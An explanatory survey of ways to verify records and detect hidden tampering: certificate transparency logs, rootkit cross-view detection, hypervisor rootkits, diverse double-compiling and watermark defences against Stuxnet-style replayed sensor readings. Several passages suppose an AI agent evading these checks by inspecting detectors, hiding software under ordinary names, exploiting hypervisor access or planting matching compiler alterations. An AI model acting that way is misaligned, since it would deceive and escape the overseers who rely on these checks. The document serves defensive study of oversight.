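Running a log used to be expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the annual cloud costs of Let's Encrypt's older logs at nearly a million dollars. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, and the logs kept them in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each. When too many people tried to read everything, the databases became overloaded, so operators limited how fast anyone could read. These limits made it harder for outsiders to spot false certificates quickly, which is the logs' main purpose.

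In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda proposed a format that stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 items each, which anyone can copy cheaply. He estimated the cost of his own log, on a single server, at around $10,000 a year.

The new format also closes a gap by having the operator add the certificate to the log before issuing a receipt. Operators of the older logs could issue a receipt at once and add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours, so until then the receipt was only a promise to add it.

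By November 2025, Chrome accepted logs in the new format from three operators (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). DeBlasio proposed that Chrome stop requiring a receipt from at least one older log. Let's Encrypt stopped adding to its older logs in December 2025 (McPherrin, 2025, *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only*).

Witness networks are less mature. In the spring of 2026, Google's TrustFabric team had test and staging witnesses running but was still preparing one for production. In June, IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* described the same situation at a smaller operator. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness is likely to run into bugs. Earlier witnesses mostly covered logs of software releases, so the certificate logs that protect ordinary browsing still depend mainly on monitors and browsers to catch a split view.

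### How logs have failed

Andrew Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a service that monitors certificate logs. His *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log.

| Failure | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate never added despite a receipt | 6 | 6 |
| Certificate added later than promised | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
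| Checkpoint inconsistent with the log | 4 | 4 |
| Data lost | 1 | 1 |
| Entry inconsistent with the log | 1 | 1 |
| Signing key compromised | 1 | 1 |

Ayer attributes only one of the 23 to a security compromise. Most came from slow merging of new certificates or from database trouble, and two from cosmic rays. He estimates that three changes to how operators run their logs would have prevented between 12 and 18 of them. Someone may still have used a split view successfully, since the list wouldn't include one that nobody noticed.

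Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single flipped bit broke a log called Yeti 2022. On June 30, 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries, computed the root and found that it didn't match the one the operator had signed. Chrome's team had noticed problems too. Ayer traced the fault to one entry, then tried flipping each bit of its hash until he found the version in the tree.

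The operator couldn't repair the log because it had already signed a root that included the wrong hash, and finding an entry to match that hash would have required breaking the hash function. Browsers retired the log, but users weren't affected because certificates carry receipts from more than one log.

Witnesses can guarantee that everyone sees the same log, but they would not have caught this error. The wrong hash was part of every later version of the tree, so the consistency proofs would have been valid. Someone still has to check the entries. Cert Spotter caught the error because it downloaded them and recomputed everything.

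Old logs also disappear for ordinary reasons, since operators switch them off after the certificates they recorded expire. When Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, announced such a shutdown, Valsorda asked for the log's last contents to be put in a public archive. SSLMate, Ayer's company, also keeps the contents of every certificate log in a 51-terabyte database, according to *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*. An operator who wanted to rewrite an old log would have to deal with copies like these.

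A log's shutdown can look like an attack to a monitor. According to the discussion in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, the operator of the Tuscolo2025h2 log brought it back online in January 2026 after a planned shutdown, partly to stop monitors from raising alarms.

### What a public log could prove about an agent

Bayer and colleagues suggested in 1992 that a company might chain its own accounting records and regularly send the latest hash to an outside service, which would combine it with other people's hashes. The operator of an AI agent could do the same with the agent's log. Logs for this use already exist. Sigsum, for instance, records signed hashes of data, so the data can stay private.

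Publishing the hashes would prove that the records existed by a certain time, but not that they were true. Similarly, Haber and Stornetta write that a document's time-stamp is evidence only against backdating. A certificate log would have preserved the intruder's false Google certificate. A witness's signature doesn't confirm that the contents are true either. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, it identifies only the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had seen by a certain time.

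Valsorda describes such a log as a way for its operator to stake its reputation and so give other people time to check the entries. With certificates, it is easy to find people who can check, because Google knows which certificates it asked for. It is less obvious who would recognise a false entry in an agent's log. A bank could check entries about payments and a mail provider could check entries about emails, but there may be no outside party who knows what happened inside the organisation.

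Agents' logs also have no equivalent of the browser that rejects unlogged certificates. A bank could in principle refuse an agent's payment orders unless they came with a log receipt, so the agent would have to leave a record to pay someone. But it could still read or copy a file without leaving one.

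## Rootkits, altered compilers and the comparison of two views

Investigators often have to examine a machine whose operator never published a checkpoint. They can search its files and running programs for signs of an intruder, but the intruder may control the software that displays those files and programs.

A rootkit is software that hides itself or other programs by making the operating system return false information. A program that lists the files in a folder requests the list from the operating system instead of reading the disk directly. The request and the result both pass through several layers of software. A rootkit in one of those layers can remove its own files from the result, and it can alter the list of running programs in the same way.

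Security tools on the machine usually get their information the same way, so their reports can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with the tools. Wang, Beck and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster*, infected a machine with Hacker Defender, then the most popular Windows rootkit, and ran a commercial virus scanner. The scanner's database included Hacker Defender, but the scan found nothing because the rootkit was hiding its files.

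Side effects can still expose a rootkit. From August 2004 to March 2005, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on the Vodafone Greece network, mostly those of government members and senior officials. Their rootkit ran on a telephone exchange, where it disabled the audit logs and altered the commands that listed running processes. The intruders later installed a faulty update that stopped text messages from arriving. This triggered an automatic failure report, and engineers who investigated the fault found the hidden software.

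### Comparing two lists

Cross-view detection doesn't depend on the intruder making a mistake. Microsoft's first report on the method, *Strider GhostBuster* (2004), quotes an internet saying, "When you can get the dir command to lie, it's all over" ("dir" lists files on Windows). The report suggests "The best way to hide is not trying to hide" as a new saying.

An investigator lists the files on the running machine, then restarts it from a CD with a clean operating system, so that the rootkit is not running, and lists the files on the same disk again. If a file appears only on the second list, the rootkit was probably hiding it.

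An investigator using cross-view comparison doesn't need to know how the rootkit hides its files. Some other detectors look for particular hiding techniques, but they miss rootkits that use different ones and can flag legitimate programs that use the same ones. Comparing the disk with an earlier snapshot also catches malicious software that doesn't hide, but it flags every ordinary update too. Cross-view comparison produces few false alarms because legitimate programs rarely hide.

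Restarting a machine is inconvenient, so GhostBuster also has a quicker mode that makes both lists on the running system. It gets one list through the usual requests and the other by reading the disk's index directly. Comparing the two exposes a rootkit that interferes only with the usual requests. But a rootkit with enough privileges can interfere with the second reading too, so Wang and colleagues call that reading an approximation of the truth. After a full-system compromise, only the clean restart gives an independent list.

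### Tests on twelve hiding programs

Wang and colleagues tested GhostBuster on twelve programs, including rootkits, keyloggers and commercial products for hiding folders, and it detected all twelve. They also measured scan times and false alarms on eight computers. The table gives the results for the quicker mode, with some programs counted in more than one row.

| What the programs hid | Programs detected | Scan time | False alarms |
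|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 10 of 10 | 30 seconds to 7 minutes, but 38 minutes on the largest disk | None |
| Settings that start programs automatically | 6 of 6 | 18 to 63 seconds | 1, from a corrupted entry |
| Running programs and their components | 5 of 5 | 1 to 5 seconds | None |

Starting from the CD typically added one and a half to three minutes. It also caused some false alarms, because the machine kept writing log files and temporary files between the two scans, but there were few enough for a person to check by hand. Seven of the computers had at most two false alarms each. The eighth had seven, which fell to two when the researchers switched off one background service.

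One rootkit, FU, initially evaded GhostBuster's quicker mode. FU removed a program from the list Windows uses to report what is running, but the program kept running. GhostBuster was using the same list as its second view, so the two views agreed. It detected FU only after the researchers switched to another list, which Windows keeps for a different purpose.

These results are encouraging, but presumably nobody had written any of the twelve programs to defeat GhostBuster. Wang and colleagues also left out several kinds of concealment, such as code stored in a computer's firmware (the built-in software that starts it) and code that runs inside a legitimate program. Firmware also starts the clean CD, so a computer with compromised firmware might not give a clean view even when started from the CD. In 2015 it emerged that firmware on some Lenovo computers reinstalled Lenovo software after the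 owner installed a fresh copy of Windows. An investigator can avoid this problem by reading the disk on a different computer.

Restarting also clears the machine's memory, including any program that exists only there. To get an outside view of memory, the researchers made Windows crash and save a copy of its memory to disk. They acknowledge that a future rootkit could remove itself from the copy, and recommend separate hardware that reads memory without the operating system's help.

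The researchers also ran GhostBuster's comparison inside the virus scanner that had missed Hacker Defender. If the rootkit hid its files from the scanner, the comparison would expose it, and if it didn't, the scanner would recognise them. But this works only for malicious software that the scanner already recognises. A new program that an AI agent wrote and left in plain view under an ordinary name might pass both checks.

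Cross-view comparison also can't detect most forged logs, because it looks for differences between what is on the disk and what the system displays. If an intruder rewrites a log on the disk, the inside and outside views both show the rewritten log. The method could still reveal a program the intruder left behind to keep altering records, which would give investigators reason to distrust the log.

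### The rootkit on Sony's music CDs

The best-known discovery by cross-view detection was accidental. In October 2005, Mark Russinovich was testing a new version of RootkitRevealer, a free tool he had co-written that looked for discrepancies much as GhostBuster's quicker mode did. He scanned one of his own computers, and the tool reported a hidden folder, several hidden drivers and a hidden application. In a blog post preserved in *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit* (Hettinga, 2005), he wrote that he would have suspected a bug in the tool if the file names had not looked so suspicious.

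He used two of his other tools to look for whatever started the rootkit, but they found nothing. He then examined the core of the running system and found a driver that intercepted requests and hid everything whose name began with a certain prefix. When he gave a copy of the Notepad text editor a name with that prefix, the copy disappeared too.

The files carried the name of a company that made copy protection for music CDs, and Russinovich remembered buying a protected CD from Sony BMG. The CD's software had installed the rootkit. Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, report that Sony BMG had used this system on 52 titles and more than 4.7 million discs. The company recalled the discs and faced class-action lawsuits. Meanwhile, other malicious software had begun using the rootkit to hide itself.

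Russinovich had the expertise to confirm the alarm, but many users might have dismissed it as a fault in the tool. The rootkit was also on millions of discs, which made it more likely to reach someone like him. An intruder who targets a single organisation might never encounter such a person.

*Fast User-Mode Rootkit Scanner for the Enterprise* (Wang and Beck, December 2005) presented a faster cross-view scanner for companies to detect rootkits that run outside the operating system's core. These rootkits are less powerful than those that run inside it, but they were widely used because they are more reliable and easier to move between systems.

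### Could the whole system be an imitation?

In *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection* (2005), the Polish security researcher Joanna Rutkowska wrote that by mid-2005 many people had started to think cross-view comparison would detect every rootkit. A year later, she presented Blue Pill, a rootkit that took a different approach.

Blue Pill used a virtual machine, an imitation of a computer that runs as software on a real one. The program that runs virtual machines is called a hypervisor. Earlier in 2006, a research project called SubVirt had shown that a rootkit could act as a hypervisor and run underneath the victim's operating system by putting it in a virtual machine. Even an unmodified operating system would then return wrong results, because the intruder would control the imitation hardware it runs on.

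Blue Pill's creators claimed it was undetectable. The following year, American researchers challenged them to a detection contest, and the creators responded with a list of rules, according to *Virtualization Rootkit Wars* (2007).

Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues also replied in 2007, in *Compatibility is Not Transparency*. They argued that ordinary programs run well on a virtual machine because they never examine it closely. A program that does examine it can find three kinds of difference from real hardware.

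Some of the differences are in the hardware that the system appears to have. One company's virtual machines always imitated the same old chipset, so a system could appear to have two AMD processors and 8 gigabytes of memory on an Intel circuit board from the 1990s. A hypervisor could imitate more plausible hardware, but its developers would have to write and maintain accurate imitations of many complicated devices.

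A hypervisor also uses some of the machine's resources. The researchers wrote a program that measured the size of a small store inside the processor, then measured it again while repeatedly triggering the hypervisor. The store seemed smaller the second time because the hypervisor was using part of it.

Timing is the hardest difference to hide. Some operations take much longer on a virtual machine, sometimes a thousand times longer, while others are suspiciously fast. Reading from a device might take a hundred processor cycles on real hardware but only one on virtual hardware. The hypervisor could falsify the machine's clock, but a detector can avoid using a clock by running two operations side by side and counting how often each finishes.

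To pass every such test, the hypervisor would have to simulate the whole machine with exact timing. Garfinkel and colleagues cite simulators of this kind that ran about 25,000 times slower than real hardware. At that speed, one second's work takes almost seven hours. Anyone communicating with the machine over a network would notice the delay, and imitating the hardware's internal timing more closely would make the delay longer.

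The researchers also argue that intruders have little reason to use a rootkit like Blue Pill, which moves the operating system onto a virtual machine. It is very hard to tell whether someone has compromised an operating system, but much easier to tell whether it is running on a virtual machine, so the rootkit makes the intrusion easier to detect.

The argument against a perfect imitation seems strong, but the paper describes only one experiment. The headline of a Slashdot post about it, *VM-Based Rootkits Proved Easily Detectable* (paleshadows), overstates the result. The paper also assumes that the hypervisor doesn't interfere with the detector. Garfinkel and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to know about a detector beforehand to interfere with it, so a new one would still work. This would be less reassuring if the intruder were an AI that could read an unfamiliar program and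 work out its purpose before letting it run.

### When most servers are virtual anyway

Most servers now run as virtual machines, so detecting a hypervisor no longer shows that anything is wrong. Garfinkel and colleagues expected virtual machines to become common, but saw this mainly as good news for defenders. Some defenders who studied malware in virtual machines feared that it would behave differently there. Garfinkel and colleagues replied that malware that avoided virtual machines would miss many valuable targets. They did not discuss how the same trend would weaken their case against hypervisor rootkits.

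The physical part of their argument still holds. If an intruder inserts a second hypervisor beneath a virtual server, the extra layer uses time and memory. But to detect it, a verifier now has to compare the server with a clean virtual server of the same type instead of real hardware, and the difference would probably be smaller. It would also be harder to measure on a shared machine, where speed depends on what other customers are doing.

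An intruder who takes over the existing hypervisor doesn't need to add another layer, and a few changes to that hypervisor might have no measurable effect on timing. An AI agent that administers an organisation's virtual servers might already have this kind of access, in which case timing checks would offer little protection.

Virtual servers make it easier to get an outside view if the hypervisor has not been compromised. Wang and colleagues infected a virtual machine with the rootkit Hacker Defender, switched it off and read its disk from the host computer. Comparing this scan with one taken inside the machine revealed all the hidden files. There were no false alarms because nothing on the disk had changed between the scans.

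Monitoring software on the host can also inspect the memory of a running virtual machine. It reads only raw data, though, which must be interpreted to identify files, programs and connections. If the software relies on the virtual machine's own operating system to organise that data in the usual way, an intruder in the virtual machine can mislead it. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks. In that case, the second view still depends on information from inside the compromised system.

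Much of the current effort goes into stopping rootkits from loading. The 64-bit versions of Windows require drivers in the system's core to carry a valid signature, and some machines record what they load as they start (measured boot). Garfinkel and colleagues had suggested a similar defence against hypervisor rootkits, in which a small program refuses to load any unsigned hypervisor. Investigators still use cross-view comparison, memory analysis and clean restarts on machines that may already have a rootkit. It isn't clear whether defenders are keeping up with rootkits, or with anti-forensics in general.

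### A compiler that altered other programs

Even a clean restart relies on software that somebody had to build. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, which the machine runs. Reviewers usually read the source code and assume that the executable does the same thing.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in a 1984 lecture why this assumption can fail. As *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) recounts, Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret way in whenever it translated the Unix login program. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete every trace of them from the source code, and each new compiler would still contain them.

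Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the possibility ten years earlier in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. Thompson carried out the attack against another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and the group never noticed. He had also altered the tool that displays an executable's instructions so that it left out the ones he had added, much as a rootkit hides files. He later said that the compiler never left Bell Labs.

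Recompiling everything from clean source code doesn't help, because the altered compiler does the recompiling. Testing is unlikely to help either, since the compiler behaves normally except when it translates one of the chosen programs. For years, many people in computer security believed that nobody could detect a successful attack of this kind.

### Checking a compiler with a second one

David A. Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler as the outside view. Henry Spencer outlined the idea in a short message in 1998, and Wheeler later worked out when it is valid and tried it.

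Suppose A is the compiler under suspicion, s is its published source code, and T is a different compiler. In the simplest case, A's developers built it by compiling s with an earlier build of s. The test then has three steps.

1. Compile s with T. Call the result B₁.
2. Compile s again, this time with B₁. Call the result B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ and A will almost certainly be different files, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. But if A is a faithful compilation of s, both files carry out the instructions in s, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with A reproduces A, so compiling s with B₁ should produce a file, B₂, that is identical to A. If A contains something that is not in s, B₂ won't contain it and the comparison will fail.

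Wheeler proved this formally and had software check the proofs. The main proof assumes that T translates s correctly, so B₁ does what s specifies. It also assumes that s describes a compiler that can translate s correctly. B₂ therefore corresponds exactly to s, and so does A if it is identical to B₂. The proof requires no assumption about where A came from or who had access to it.

A second proof shows that B₂ and A will match if the developers really built A from s and the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one, and the reason may be innocent.

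### How far the second compiler has to be trusted

T only has to translate one program, s, correctly. It can be slow or full of errors, and can even contain malicious code, as long as none of this affects that translation. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files have to meet the same condition.

To pass the test with an altered A, an attacker would have to make T add exactly the same alterations. The attacker usually doesn't know which compiler the tester will choose, and the tester can repeat the test with several or use one nobody else has seen. Wheeler points out that attackers normally have the advantage in computer security because they need to find only one weakness, but here they would have to alter every compiler the tester might use.

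One objection is that two compilers might share errors. In an experiment in the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification, and the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that the test is meant to catch a deliberate alteration that reproduces itself, which takes clever programming and is extremely unlikely to appear in two compilers by accident. An ordinary error in both compilers could still go unnoticed.

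The test also doesn't show that the source code is safe. If s contains a backdoor into the login program, an uncompromised compiler will compile it faithfully. An attacker could also add malicious code to one version of the source and remove it from the next, leaving the alteration only in the executables. Testers would therefore need to check every version, or at least choose versions unpredictably.

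A compromised machine could also provide a clean copy of the compiler for testing while running an altered one. Wheeler recommends switching the machine off and reading the compiler directly from its storage, for the same reason that GhostBuster uses a clean CD.

### What happened in the experiments

Wheeler tried the test on four compilers. Two were in real use: tcc, a small C compiler, and GCC, a very widely used one. The other two were small Lisp compilers, one unaltered and one altered, that another researcher had written to demonstrate Thompson's attack.

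| Compiler tested | Second compiler | First result | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcc | GCC | Mismatch | Two programming errors in tcc |
| Lisp, honest | GNU Clisp | Match | |
| Lisp, altered | GNU Clisp | Mismatch | The planted alteration |
| GCC | Intel's compiler | Mismatch | The build process failed to rebuild one library |

The altered Lisp compiler had passed the usual checks. It translated an ordinary program correctly, and it could reproduce itself from the honest compiler's source code. But the comparison revealed the alteration, and the extra material in the executable plainly referred to a login program.

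Both real compilers also failed to match at first, for reasons unrelated to tampering. tcc had two errors. It never set two unused bytes, so they contained whatever happened to be in memory, and it made some of its output slightly longer than necessary. According to GCC's instructions, the final stage rebuilt the whole compiler, but it copied one library from an earlier stage. After Wheeler corrected these problems, the results for both compilers matched exactly.

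These false alarms took a lot of work to explain, and they mean that a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack until someone finds the cause. A match is much stronger evidence against an attack, because an altered compiler would be extremely unlikely to produce one by chance.

Wheeler tested the real compilers as demonstrations, not because he suspected an attack. In the tcc test, GCC was the second compiler but had also built the first tcc in the chain, so it was not independent. Wheeler had more reason to trust Intel's compiler for the GCC test because a different organisation had written it under a different licence.

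### Building the same program twice

Wheeler had hoped to test a copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. He and a colleague couldn't recreate it because the Fedora project had not recorded everything that went into building it, so he built a new copy for the experiment.

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same executable. This can fail if, for example, the compiler inserts the date into its output, uses random numbers, or orders items by their location in memory. GCC included the name of the folder in which Wheeler had built it, so he had to use the same folder name for the test.

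Reproducible builds help detect an intruder who tampers with a program after its developers have published the source code. Several people can build the program separately and compare hashes, so the intruder would have to compromise all of them to avoid detection. But if they all use the same altered compiler, they will all get the same altered program. Ruling out Thompson's attack therefore also requires a second compiler, which is useful only if builds are reproducible.

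Most people will never run either check. Wheeler suggests that trusted organisations could run them and publish the hashes of executables that match their source code. This would also work for secret source code, but outsiders could not check whether the source was malicious.

### When an AI writes the second compiler

Wheeler named the shortage of suitable second compilers as a practical problem with the method. AI has made new ones much cheaper. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 AI agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

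The compiler was not very reliable. Regehr (2026) cites tests in which it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one random program generator and 5 of 101 from another. He places it somewhere above a student project but far below established compilers such as GCC.

It might still be good enough for Wheeler's test, which requires the second compiler to translate only one program correctly. If it made a mistake on that program, the result would most likely be a mismatch, which would waste the tester's time but wouldn't hide an attack.

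The second compiler's independence is harder to judge. Wheeler's reply to the Knight and Leveson objection relies on nobody having planted the same alteration in both compilers. AI agents now write a lot of software, including some of the tools people use to check them. If the same model worked on both compilers and had some reason to alter one, it might alter the other in the same way. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, but perhaps not by much if the models had learned from similar data or one had helped build the other.

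An AI agent can't have planted anything in a compiler built before such agents existed, as long as the tester gets it from a disc or archive that no agent could have changed since. The tester would also need an equally trustworthy machine to run it on, and source code simple enough for an old compiler to translate.

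## Stuxnet's replayed readings and how to detect a replay

A rootkit makes a computer misreport its own files. Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, could also make a control system misreport the state of the machinery. It was designed to push the plant's centrifuges outside their limits while the control room's readings stayed normal.

Centrifuges separate uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Natanz ran them in groups of 164, called cascades. Stuxnet infected the controllers, the industrial computers that read the sensors, operated the valves and motors, and sent readings to the control room's software.

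### What the control room saw

The older of the two versions of the attack described in Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) raised the gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings beforehand and looped them during the attack. The recording went to the operators' screens, the alarm software and the plant's own control program, which kept running while its commands had no effect. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5 Disrupting Uranium Processing Natanz*, the purpose was to keep the operators unaware that anything was wrong.

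The recording could hide a large change in pressure. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1*, one of the conditions for ending the attack was a pressure five times the normal value. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that one stage of the attack could last about two hours. A 21-second loop would repeat more than 340 times in that period. Real sensor readings are noisy, so a program that looked for exact repetition might well have detected the replay.

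The later version, from 2009, changed the centrifuges' rotor speed without replaying any readings. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. Meanwhile, the speed stored in the controller stopped updating. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen value looked normal.

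Nobody had to alter a log to produce any of these false readings. If the control room's software had signed and chained every reading it received, the log would still have passed verification, like the false test results that Dai and colleagues fed to an agent and its transcript.

Someone submitted a sample of the older version to a public scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it as Stuxnet for about five years. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* dates the earliest sample of the later version to June 2009, and a Belarusian antivirus company reported that version a year later. By September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The later version was easier to find because it spread much more aggressively. Neither discovery came from an operator who noticed a wrong reading. Engineers who inspected the controllers would not have seen the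 altered code, because Stuxnet hid it.

### What the false readings could not hide

A broken centrifuge stays broken even if its readings are false. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem that directly affected at least 11 cascades in one part of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. It estimates that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time.

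The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear sites, had its own evidence of this. Zetter (2011) reports in Wired that workers had to line up discarded centrifuges for the agency to inspect, and that surveillance cameras recorded them. Stuxnet could not alter the agency's footage. Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its centrifuges a year, or about 800 of the 8,700 installed, so replacing 1,000 within a few months was unusual.

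The footage didn't show why the centrifuges had broken. Langner warns that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. The timing also fits the later version of Stuxnet better than the older one. So the replacements are weak evidence of how much damage the replayed pressure readings concealed.

Langner thinks that staff could also have heard a whole cascade slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. Stuxnet caused unusual traffic between the monitoring computers and the controllers, which his team noticed within hours in its laboratory. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the Iranian team had run no such tests in 2010.

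Frequent breakdowns at the plant made any damage from Stuxnet look less suspicious. Centrifuges broke so often that Iran had built a system to isolate the failed ones and keep the rest running. The control room showed each isolated centrifuge as a grey dot, and a few grey dots were normal.

The attackers also seem to have limited the damage. Langner argues that they could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks they wanted to wear the centrifuges out early instead. If he is right, the attackers had to limit what they did to the plant to keep the false readings believable.

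### Adding a secret signal to the commands

The engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replayed readings in 2009, before anyone had publicly reported Stuxnet. Their abstract, in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares the attack to intruders replaying a security video so they can work unnoticed. An attacker can do this without understanding the plant, as long as they know it normally runs steadily, so that yesterday's readings will look plausible today.

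A defence now called physical watermarking adds a small random signal to the controller's commands. The plant responds slightly to each random change, and that response should appear in the readings. A recording contains the response to old changes instead of the current ones.

Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of these methods, set out the mathematics. At step k, let xₖ be the state of the plant (the true pressures, for example), uₖ the command and yₖ the sensor reading. The model is

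xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

Here A describes how the plant changes by itself, B how commands affect it, and C how the state shows up in the readings. The terms wₖ and vₖ are random noise in the plant and the sensors. The controller normally calculates the best command, u*ₖ, from its estimate of the state. With a watermark it sends

uₖ = u*ₖ + Δuₖ

where Δuₖ is a fresh random value with an average of zero and a covariance of Q. For a single command, Q is just the variance, a measure of how large the random changes are.

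The detector uses the model and the commands, including the watermark, to predict each reading. Let rₖ be the difference between the actual and predicted readings, and V the covariance these errors have in normal operation. The test statistic adds up the squared errors over the last T readings, scaled by their normal size:

gₖ = Σ rᵢᵀ V⁻¹ rᵢ, for i from k − T + 1 to k

The detector raises an alarm if gₖ exceeds a threshold. With m sensors and no attack, gₖ follows a chi-squared distribution and averages mT. Under a replay, its long-run average rises to

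mT + 2T · tr(CᵀV⁻¹CU)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and U is the covariance of the watermark's accumulated effect on the estimated state. The factor of 2 is there because the errors contain two unrelated random signals: the old watermark in the recording and the new one in the prediction.

Without a watermark, the second term is zero. In many control systems, the controller's predictions then come to match the recording, and the detector raises alarms no more often than its normal false-alarm rate. In some systems the predictions don't come to match, so the detector catches a replay even without a watermark.

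### What detection costs

The watermark's random changes make the controller slightly worse at its job. Engineers measure this with a penalty that combines how far the plant strays from its target and how much effort the controller uses. The watermark adds tr(MQ) to the penalty, where M is a fixed matrix for the plant and Q is the watermark's covariance matrix. The added penalty and the rise in the test statistic are both proportional to Q, so doubling Q doubles them.

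A made-up plant with one command and one reading shows how this works. Suppose B, C and V all equal 1, and half of any disturbance to the estimate remains after each step. If the watermark's variance is 0.375, its accumulated effect is

U = 0.375 / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.5

Each reading then adds an average of 2 to the test statistic under a replay, instead of the usual 1. Over ten readings, the average total rises from 10 to 20. A threshold of 18.3 gives false alarms in 5% of clean ten-reading windows and catches about half of the replayed ones. If windows were independent, a replay lasting five windows would go undetected about 3% of the time, but the detector would raise a false alarm in about 23% of clean periods of that length. A stronger watermark would let the operator set a higher threshold and have fewer false alarms, but it would worsen control performance.

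Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, simulated a standard test system in which two pumps control the water levels in two of four tanks. They averaged 1,000 runs, each with a replay that began after ten seconds. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a watermark that raised the control cost by 30%, the average test statistic rose above the alarm threshold during the replay. Without a watermark, it stayed near its usual value.

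An increase of 30% could be a lot for a plant that is rarely attacked. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) optimises the watermark to give the best chance of detection for a given loss of control performance. For a plant with several commands, the best watermark of this simple kind changes them all together in fixed proportions, by a random amount each time. The watermark can also be used only at intervals, which reduces the loss of performance but leaves the plant unprotected in between.

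One later design avoids this drawback by transforming the sensor readings instead of the commands. The receiving end reverses the transformation, so the controller works with the true readings. But this doesn't protect against someone who interferes with the sensor itself. Weerakkody and colleagues make the same objection to relying on encryption, since an attacker can hold a heater next to a temperature sensor without needing a key.

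### Where the secret has to be

Watermarking works only if the intruder can't learn the random signal in time to use it. The basic scheme tolerates an intruder who can read and replace every sensor reading, but it assumes the intruder can't read the commands. The defender also needs a good model of the plant and a detector that the intruder doesn't control.

Stuxnet ran on the controllers, so it would have violated these assumptions. It could in principle have read a watermark generated on an infected controller, and it could have interfered with a detector running there. Both the watermark and the readings used to check it would have had to come from separate equipment.

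Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, have the signal added by the actuator, the device that carries out a command, such as a motor or a valve. The signal is kept secret from the sensors, and they show that a compromised sensor can't distort its readings significantly without being detected. This moves the secret closer to the physical process, but someone still has to protect the actuator from tampering. Langner thinks Stuxnet also fed false information to the smaller devices that controlled the pressure valves at Natanz, so even equipment further down the line might not have been safe.

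### An intruder who can simulate the plant

An intruder who knows the watermark and has an accurate model of the plant can calculate how an undisturbed plant would have responded and report that instead of a recording. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, proved that Mo and Sinopoli's detector cannot catch an intruder who knows the watermark exactly, and showed in simulation that an intruder who learns the plant's behaviour can evade it. They proposed using several watermarks, which also detected this intruder in their simulations.

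Weerakkody and colleagues describe attacks that checking for the watermark doesn't catch. An intruder with a good model of the plant can change the readings in a way that doesn't depend on the defender's commands, so the readings still contain the right response to the watermark. In their view, the defender then has to make the plant itself harder to predict.

Weerakkody and colleagues describe a defence they call a moving target. The defender attaches an extra system with its own sensors to the plant, and keeps changing how that system responds according to a secret random sequence. Interfering with the plant also affects the extra system, but an intruder who doesn't know the sequence can't work out what its sensors should show. They compare these readings to a message authentication code (MAC), with the secret sequence as the key.

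They tested this on the simulated water tanks, against an intruder who could read and change all commands and readings. An intruder who also knew the secret changes could alter the water levels considerably and remain completely undetected. The detector easily caught an intruder who knew only the probabilities from which the defender drew the changes, even with a false-alarm rate of one in ten million.

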